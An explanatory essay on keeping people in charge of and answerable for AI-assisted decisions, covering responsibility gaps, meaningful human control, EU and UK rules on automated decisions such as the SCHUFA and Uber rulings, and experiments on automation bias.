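# Human control of AI-assisted decisions: who decides, which steps cannot be skipped, and who answers for failure

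## What the three requirements are and why they arose

Human control of AI-assisted decisions is the problem of keeping people in charge of a decision, and answerable for it, when software does much of the judging. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, hospitals use it to read scans, and welfare agencies use it to look for overpayments. People who write rules for these systems usually want a human involved somewhere, but they disagree about what that human must be able to do. Three structural requirements underlie the disagreement. The first is that an identifiable person or institution makes the decision. The second is that no one acting alone can skip the agreed steps or change the agreed standards. The third is that someone is assigned in advance to take over and answer for the failure when control fails.

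### One refused loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system. The company that built it is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. The system gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the bank refuses anyone below 60. That cut-off is a decision standard, the rule, threshold or criterion by which an organisation decides cases. Bank policy requires a loan officer to read the file for errors before any refusal goes out. An applicant scores 54 and receives a refusal letter.

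The responsible decision-maker is the identifiable person or institution that has authority over the decision and must answer for it. The loan officer is a reviewer, a person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. One person can be both, but here the applicant rings the bank and finds that there is no decision-maker, because nobody had the authority to approve the loan. The officer only confirms that the file is complete, the lending department treats the score as final, and the provider correctly points out that the bank chose the cut-off. The decision-maker is missing even though every step took place, nobody tampered with the standard, and the bank has a fund to compensate applicants for errors.

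Suppose the bank still has the fund, and now also has a head of lending who decides on refusals and answers for them by name. In a busy month, a branch manager tells officers to confirm refusals without opening the files, and an analyst raises the cut-off score to 65 to reduce defaults. The bank then refuses an applicant who scored 62, under a rule that nobody approved. The bank lacks procedural integrity, which means that people actually carry out the required steps and that only an authorised party can waive or change them, on the record. The usual protection is change control, a procedure that specifies who may alter a system or decision standard, on what evidence, and with whose approval.

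In a final version, the head of lending decides and the staff follow every step, but a faulty software update corrupts the income data for two weeks. Nobody is assigned to process applications by hand, and the contract with the provider does not specify who compensates the people turned away. The bank never assigned fallback responsibility, which is the duty to take over when a system fails, to answer for the failure, or to compensate those harmed. Different parties can hold these duties, so it helps to specify which one is meant each time. An officer who notices the fault on the second day but can only send an email also lacks stop authority, which is the power to halt a system or decision rather than only advise someone else to halt it.

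The bank failed differently each time, and fixing one failure did nothing for the others.

### Causing, explaining, taking the blame, paying

These ideas go by other names in other fields. Lawyers talk about accountability, due process and liability; engineers about change management and fail-safes; auditors about internal controls; and philosophers and arms-control diplomats about meaningful human control. The terms overlap but are not equivalent. "Responsible" causes the most confusion because it covers at least four different relations to an outcome.

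In the case of the corrupted income data, the update caused the refusal, and perhaps only an engineer at the provider can explain it. The applicant blames the officer whose name is on the letter, and the bank or its insurer pays. These four answers are consistent, but an argument that establishes one and then assumes another without support will go wrong.

The best-known argument in the field, Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for machines. If an operator uses a machine as the manual says and it behaves as the manual says, the operator answers for the result. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Both rules depend on control, because a person is responsible only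 if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.

Machines that keep learning in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting and lose a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. The lift may be mathematically certain to approach the shortest average wait, but it learns by trial and error, so errors along the way are part of the design. The building's owner did not choose the behaviour either. When someone is harmed through a machine and no person seems fairly responsible, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

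He did consider having a human expert verify the output. He dismissed the idea in a footnote to another example, a system that diagnoses lung cancer, because that system was meant for places where no expert is available. That reason does not apply to a bank that employs loan officers, and most of the later debate turned to human review as the remedy.

The strongest reply to Matthias is that courts and legislatures can assign responsibility whether or not anyone could have predicted what the machine would do. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain harms without proof of fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that this kind of liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A statute could make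 the building's owner compensate the stranded executive, however unpredictable the lift was.

Courts have assigned liability in cases that posed harder problems than unpredictability. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) cite British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after breathing asbestos fibres at several workplaces. Nobody could establish which employer's fibres had caused the cancer, so the courts made employers liable in proportion to the exposure at each workplace, even though a given employer might not have caused the illness at all.

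The reply succeeds for compensation, and Matthias partly concedes this. His footnotes mention insurance and taxation as ways of spreading the cost of accidents, and allow that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. But he says at the start that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which leaves his argument open to the objection. The reply doesn't settle who is to blame, because no statute can make it fair to resent an engineer for something she could neither foresee nor prevent. The law also closes the gap only where the rule has been settled, and victims who need a court to settle it may wait a long time. I think the rest of Matthias's argument is more a reason to assign fallback responsibility before harm occurs than a proof that nobody can be responsible.

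### Humans in the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, while a human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. At the bank, an officer who decides each application is in the loop, and an officer who watches a dashboard for a sudden jump in refusals is on it. The labels are loose, though, because an officer who clicks "confirm" two hundred times a day is in the loop according to her job description, but it is far from clear that she controls anything.

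Chiodo and colleagues offer a sharper test, taken from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They model the whole arrangement as an "oracle machine", a program that runs by itself except at certain points, where it takes an answer from outside, in this case from a person, and uses it to continue. A "real query" is a point where the person's answer can change which outputs are still possible. The power to stop the program does not count as a real query. Their three set-ups differ in the number of real queries.

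- In trivial monitoring there are none. The person can let the program finish or halt it, and if it finishes, the output is the same whoever sits in the chair.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one. The program does its work, hands over, and the person's answer is the output.
- In involved interaction there are several, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and person and program pass the work back and forth.

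A route planner for drivers can take all three forms. It can present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start, beginning with where and when to travel. Forms that are mathematically equivalent may not be equally useful in practice. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions about a route are computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of about a million routes, but a driver could use only the questions.

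At the bank, the test identifies an officer who can hold a refusal but cannot turn it into an approval as a trivial monitor, however many files she opens. It is less useful for an officer who has the power to approve but never uses it. She may be tired, afraid of her manager, or subject to automation bias. This is the tendency, measured in experiments, to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Meaningful human involvement therefore needs a fuller definition: review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. By counting real queries, we learn about the reviewer's authority but very little about her information, competence or time. Chiodo and colleagues accept this, and pair the test with a list of ways in which the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressure can defeat a set-up that looks sound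 in theory.

They prefer involved interaction where it is feasible, but they see an "unavoidable" trade-off between technical explainability and legal responsibility. Each real query leaves a trace of what the program was doing at that point, so a long exchange breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. But it also makes it harder to establish which contribution, human or machine, produced a bad result. With a single decision at the end, the human's part is clear but the machine's reasoning is hidden.

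Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong. The mathematics defines the set-ups, but the trade-off rests on an informal argument about what the records would reveal. The trade-off also concerns one way of finding the responsible party, working backwards from the outcome to whoever influenced it most. A bank that has already named its head of lending as responsible knows who answers for the refusal, but it would still need to work out what happened in the exchange before it could blame anyone fairly or learn what to repair.

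### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person to answer for a system's failures risks blaming someone who had little control over them. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues add that this arrangement can keep a faulty system in service, because everyone attributes the failure to the human. Their main example is the safety driver in a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car, who bore both criminal and civil liability.

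The crumple zone and the responsibility gap can describe the same accident, even though one has a culprit and the other does not. If nobody is fairly to blame but the public or a court wants someone held responsible, the person nearest the controls is the easiest to blame. Chiodo and colleagues describe operators trusting the machine while designers trust the operators to catch its mistakes. So a rule that merely names a person responsible for each decision could make matters worse. The loan officer's signature protects the applicant only if the officer could have refused to sign and had reason to know when she should.

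### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners encountered the same difficulty in debates about weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems by Article 36, a British campaign group. By 2014 the phrase was a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Critics of these weapons feared that robots could not tell civilians from combatants, held that a machine should never have power over life and death, and warned that nobody would answer for war crimes. The phrase combined these concerns into one demand, that humans remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. It won wide support, probably in part because it was so imprecise. Liu and Xu find that it still has no universally accepted definition and is not part of international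 humanitarian law.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing content. They argue that presence is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present but has no real control. They also argue that even a substantial causal contribution is not enough if the person doesn't understand what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions.

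Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts of the situation. Part of the test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A credit score that follows postcode when the bank cares about ability to repay would fail for the same reason, even if its overall accuracy were good.

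Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand its capabilities and likely effects, and can also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for them. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. They all act in good faith, but none of them satisfies the condition. The same problem could arise at the bank if a modeller knew that the score was unreliable for people with short credit histories and the head of lending signed off without knowing it.

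Neither condition guarantees a good outcome. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is culpable because of that control.

Tracing comes close to the requirement of a responsible decision-maker, but adds that the decision-maker must understand the system. Procedural integrity gets less attention, but it comes up in a dispute that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report. Some scholars insist that a human must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda holds that commanders keep control if they follow NATO's targeting procedure before they release the weapon, even if no human is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that current procedures give commanders enough understanding of what they are releasing.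 If control depends on following the procedure, it also matters a great deal who can waive it, and the two conditions do not specify this.

### A pledge and a structure

Presidents Trump and Xi both endorsed human control of AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Xinhua account does not mention military decisions.

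At one point in the interview, Bessent said humans were to be involved in "any military decisions", and at another, in launching any "major military operation", which is a much smaller class. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who could only halt an attack would meet it, as would a person who presses a button when a light comes on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the commitment will work.

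A pledge like this can still be worth having, since each side can hold the other to it. A structure would specify the rank of the officer who decides, the information that officer must see and the minimum time to consider it. It would also specify who may waive the requirement in an emergency, where the waiver is recorded, and who takes command if the system malfunctions. An earlier agreement came a little closer to such a structure. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel needs people to staff it and decide what counts as an incident.

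A bank, a hospital or an AI company can have the same gap between what it promises and how it is set up. Three questions help to find that gap in each of the cases that follow: who decided, who could skip a step or change a standard, and who answered for the failure?

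## European and British law on automated decisions

An applicant in the European Union who receives the bank's refusal letter can turn first to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has applied since 2018, and courts have considered it in cases involving a credit agency and two ride-hailing companies. The EU has since added the AI Act, which regulates the companies that build and use AI systems. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it in February 2026.

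### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan applicant should have little trouble showing that the refusal was a decision with such effects. The dispute is over "solely", because a loan officer confirmed that the file was complete before the letter went out.

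EU data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines, revised in 2018, that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The loan officer had no authority to approve the loan, so the refusal was solely automated despite her signature.

The bank then needs one of three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

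Article 22's ban applies whether or not anyone complains, but when an exception allows an automated decision, a human reviews it only on request. A bank with a valid exception could refuse thousands of people by machine and assign one officer to the few who write back. Article 22 doesn't apply at all if a human is meaningfully involved from the start, so the bank has a reason to put someone in the process even if she improves nothing. Regulators and courts then have to work out whether her involvement is real. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) took up this question in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which treats meaningful intervention as what keeps a decision from being automated in the legal sense.

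### When the score is the decision

Lenders often buy scores from an outside agency, which makes it unclear whose decision Article 22 regulates. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), answered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

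The CJEU disagreed, holding that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and the agency needs an exception under Article 22.

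The judges also worried that OQ would have no way to get an explanation if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, because it would not be the decision-maker, and a lender generally does not have the information. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024), a note by the London law firm Bristows, points out that the ruling extends Article 22 to suppliers of scores in general. A company that rates tenants or job applicants for its clients could therefore be making automated decisions about people it never deals with.

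This puts the duty to explain on the party that can explain, which helps applicants. But it splits the role of responsible decision-maker, because only the agency's employees can recalculate the score and only the bank's employees can grant the loan. The right to human intervention is useful to OQ only if she reaches the right employee, and she may need one from each.

The agency's legal position also depends on how its customers use its scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal, and if so whether an exception applied. The agency may not know how heavily a bank relies on a score.

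### Whether the review was real

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached those decisions. The GDPR entitled them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" only if the decisions were automated. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed each case, an answer that a lower court had accepted in 2021.

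The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, however, found Uber's human reviews to be no more than a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in an EU agency's database of such cases. The evidence about conversations with drivers seems to have been thin. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a first warning and block, and then decided whether to make the block permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, records that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, and that the drivers' side had not shown enough to establish the same for the fourth.

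The court considered what the reviewers had done as well as whether they existed. To fall outside Article 22, Uber had to produce evidence of genuine review, and showing that it had a risk team was not enough. Under the same approach, the bank would have to show that its officers had opened files, asked questions and reversed refusals.

The other two cases concerned more routine uses of software. According to WageIndicator, the drivers in the Ola case wanted to see, among other things, the "fraud probability score" that the company gave them. The court treated several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating fraud scores. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three rulings, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests and expects large consequences for the disputed "right to an explanation" in the GDPR.

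The rulings helped the drivers find out why they had lost their accounts, but a driver who wanted the work back would still have had to show that the reason was bad.

EU lawmakers have since adopted a broader rule for consumer loans in a 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. A borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so she no longer needs to prove that the human review was a formality.

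### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act instead gives organisations like the bank duties that apply before anything has gone wrong. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts job applications among these uses. The Act divides human oversight between the provider and the deployer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button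 or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

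These rules would help the loan officer who noticed the corrupted income data but could only send an email. The provider would have to supply a way to stop the system, and the bank would have to give someone the authority to use it. But neither article requires the bank to have staff process applications by hand while the system is down, so stopping it would prevent wrong decisions but might leave applicants without a decision.

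Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule that no one can skip a step alone. But according to the Act's preamble, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and log entries may be enough to record their checks. If both look at the same picture next to the same confidence figure, they will probably make the same errors. EU or national law can also lift the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses.

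Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank changes a system's purpose in this way if it asks a general-purpose chatbot to judge whether applicants can repay. The bank then has the same duties as the maker of a credit-scoring product, including the design work under Article 14. The original provider must normally cooperate and give the bank the information it needs, but is exempt if it had clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one.

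None of this binds the bank yet, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament approved the postponement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

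Part of the reason was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that the EU only bought itself time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who thinks it demands too little could object to the delay just as strongly, since an applicant refused credit in 2027 will have to rely on Article 22.

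Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in a separate bill, to rewrite it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The bill would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would settle a long argument in lenders' favour, because a loan applicant can currently argue that an automated refusal was unnecessary when the bank has loan officers who could have decided. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the bill, and the CJEU's reading stands until they do.

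### Who compensates

These laws cover who must oversee a system in much more detail than who pays when oversight fails. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap for products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect even if nobody proves that the manufacturer was at fault. When courts assess whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could no longer escape liability simply by pointing out that the lift had changed since delivery.

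The executive stuck on the 34th floor would still get nothing, because he lost money but was not injured, and the directive does not compensate purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. It could therefore help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system, but not a loan applicant turned away by a faulty scoring system.

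The Commission had planned a second law for claims like hers. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims against deployers as well as providers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

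The refused applicant can still claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial and other damage from a breach of the regulation. The organisation that controls the data avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. But the applicant must first prove a breach, and a bank can mistakenly refuse someone without breaking any data protection rule. National contract and discrimination law, which varies from country to country, may cover some of these cases.

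### Britain's change of approach

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. British law now lets companies automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though something close to the old ban still applies to sensitive data. Under Article 22C, companies must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. For a routine loan, the practical difference from European law may be small, because a European bank can often rely on the contract exception and must then provide nearly the same safeguards.

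The threshold is now also written into Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, a discussion by London's public-sector technology office, noted this definition while the Act was still a bill. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. This requirement should count against a bank whose officers see little apart from the score.

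Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them, so any change is public and no minister can make it alone. This is a respectable process for controlling changes, but what the regulations could say is more worrying. A future regulation could declare a weak form of review meaningful for a whole class of cases, and no court could then find, as the Amsterdam court did, that the review was symbolic.

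If a human is meaningfully involved in a decision, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, even where AI heavily influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes to cover some of these cases with an older rule, the duty of British public authorities to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary thought the council could not select pupils in time and ordered it to go ahead with the previous plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock found that the education secretary had never established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

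Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation must inquire into the tool as well as the case. The official should know whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is, and should inquire further the more she relies on it. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's guidance for councils, applies the same duty to data. A council that cannot explain where a tool's key inputs came from, or how good they are, may struggle to defend the decision.

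The argument is attractive because it covers the official who signs in good faith but knows nothing about what she is signing. Its weakness is that courts let an authority choose what to inquire into, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the result. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is adequate, because the more an authority depends on a tool, the more central information about that tool becomes to a rational decision. That may be right, but it is an argument about how courts ought to apply the duty. The duty also binds only public bodies, so it does not help the bank's applicant, and a successful claimant usually wins a fresh decision rather than money.

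Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a broader law. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concludes that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes how that might work. Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have due diligence obligations when designing, developing or deploying it, scaled to their role and the seriousness of the risk. Systems that pose a high risk of harm to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the law would ban the most dangerous uses.

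The committee states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, draws on engineering to add that the reviewer also needs genuine permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but wrote in a personal capacity. The government had two months to reply to the committee, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

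### What the rules assume about reviewers

All of these laws depend on a person who can catch the machine's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined that idea in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers wrong and illustrates each with a case. It doesn't interpret the law, and a single case can't show how often an assumption fails, but the list is useful for testing the legislation.

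The law guards well against the assumption that human oversight can make up for a poor system. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must meet separate requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a provider cannot release a bad product and rely on loan officers to correct it. The EDPS illustrates this mistake with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers counted on doctors to notice, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system.

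Another assumption on the list is that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system. The legal test in both Article 22 and its British replacement is similar, but the supervision must be meaningful. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default", under which the organisation treats the system as if it decided alone. The Amsterdam court came close to this when it looked for proof of real review. But a driver had to go to court to obtain that scrutiny, and most people who receive a refusal letter will not bring a case.

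A Polish case shows why it is hard to verify the authority that Article 26 requires. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but they had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A deployer could assign such advisers under Article 26, document their training and authority, and appear to comply. To find out whether the advisers could use that authority, an inspector would need to know how often they changed a result and what happened to them when they did.

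The EDPS's example from England is less apt. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. That is a serious failing, but the group was advising on the decision standard rather than reviewing individual grades. Giving reviewers more authority over their own cases would not have helped students whose grades were wrong because the formula was flawed.

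Article 14 requires only that the system's design enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness does not guarantee that reviewers will resist the bias, and experiments give some reason to doubt that they do. The law also mostly relies on the system or the person to notice an unusual case. The EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers built in a way to hand over to a person. Article 14 gives the overseer a stop button but largely leaves her to recognise when to use it.

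None of these laws deals directly with what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions". An officer may be competent, informed and free to overrule the score, and still refuse doubtful applicants because her employer rewards low default rates. The EDPS also warns organisations not to misuse human oversight as a fallback when systems fail, and cites Elish's "moral crumple zone" elsewhere in the same paper. Article 26 sets no penalty for the officer, but the bank could easily use her assigned role as a reason to blame her.

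### A duty without the evidence

A more basic objection is that the law often places a duty on someone who lacks the technical evidence to fulfil it. The lender in the SCHUFA case could not explain the score. A council that uses a third party's platform may not know what data went into a recommendation, and the committee in London heard the same about deployers generally. If this is normal, requiring "competence and authority" will not help much, because even a competent officer with full authority has nothing to check the score against.

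The AI Act responds mainly by requiring documentation. The provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, known limits and required oversight measures, and the system must record events automatically. But for most listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the deployer mainly receives the provider's own account of the system. Under Article 25, a bank that turns a chatbot into a credit scorer against the provider's clear instructions takes on all the provider's duties and loses the right to the provider's help. The bank is at fault, but that does not help the applicant, because the bank must explain her refusal and is unable to.

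Courts have done more to make the evidence available, at least to individuals. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on the case of an Austrian known as CK, whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the company responsible for the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The Amsterdam court had already refused to let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions.

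This evidence arrives late and for one person at a time, and a company can still resist a court ruling. On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports a penalty of €4,000 a day and a total of €584,000, which equals 146 days of penalties.

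## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

A loan officer with the file, the time and the authority to overrule an AI system's score may still let a wrong refusal go out. She may follow the score even though the file contradicts it, which psychologists call an error of commission. She may also miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which they call an error of omission. Or she may overrule a correct score. The legal test of meaningful human involvement mostly concerns whether she could change the outcome. Experiments can measure how often reviewers correct wrong outcomes and how often they introduce new errors.

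### Following wrong advice

Researchers usually measure automation bias by mixing wrong advice with correct advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians trained in using AI to diagnose six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations. They randomly assigned some of the physicians to a group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group's diagnostic scores were about 14 percentage points lower than those of the group with unaltered recommendations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a similar result from a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with incorrect advice than with no advice.

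The largest effect comes from an experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest estimate available. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave.

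In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked without AI, while others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

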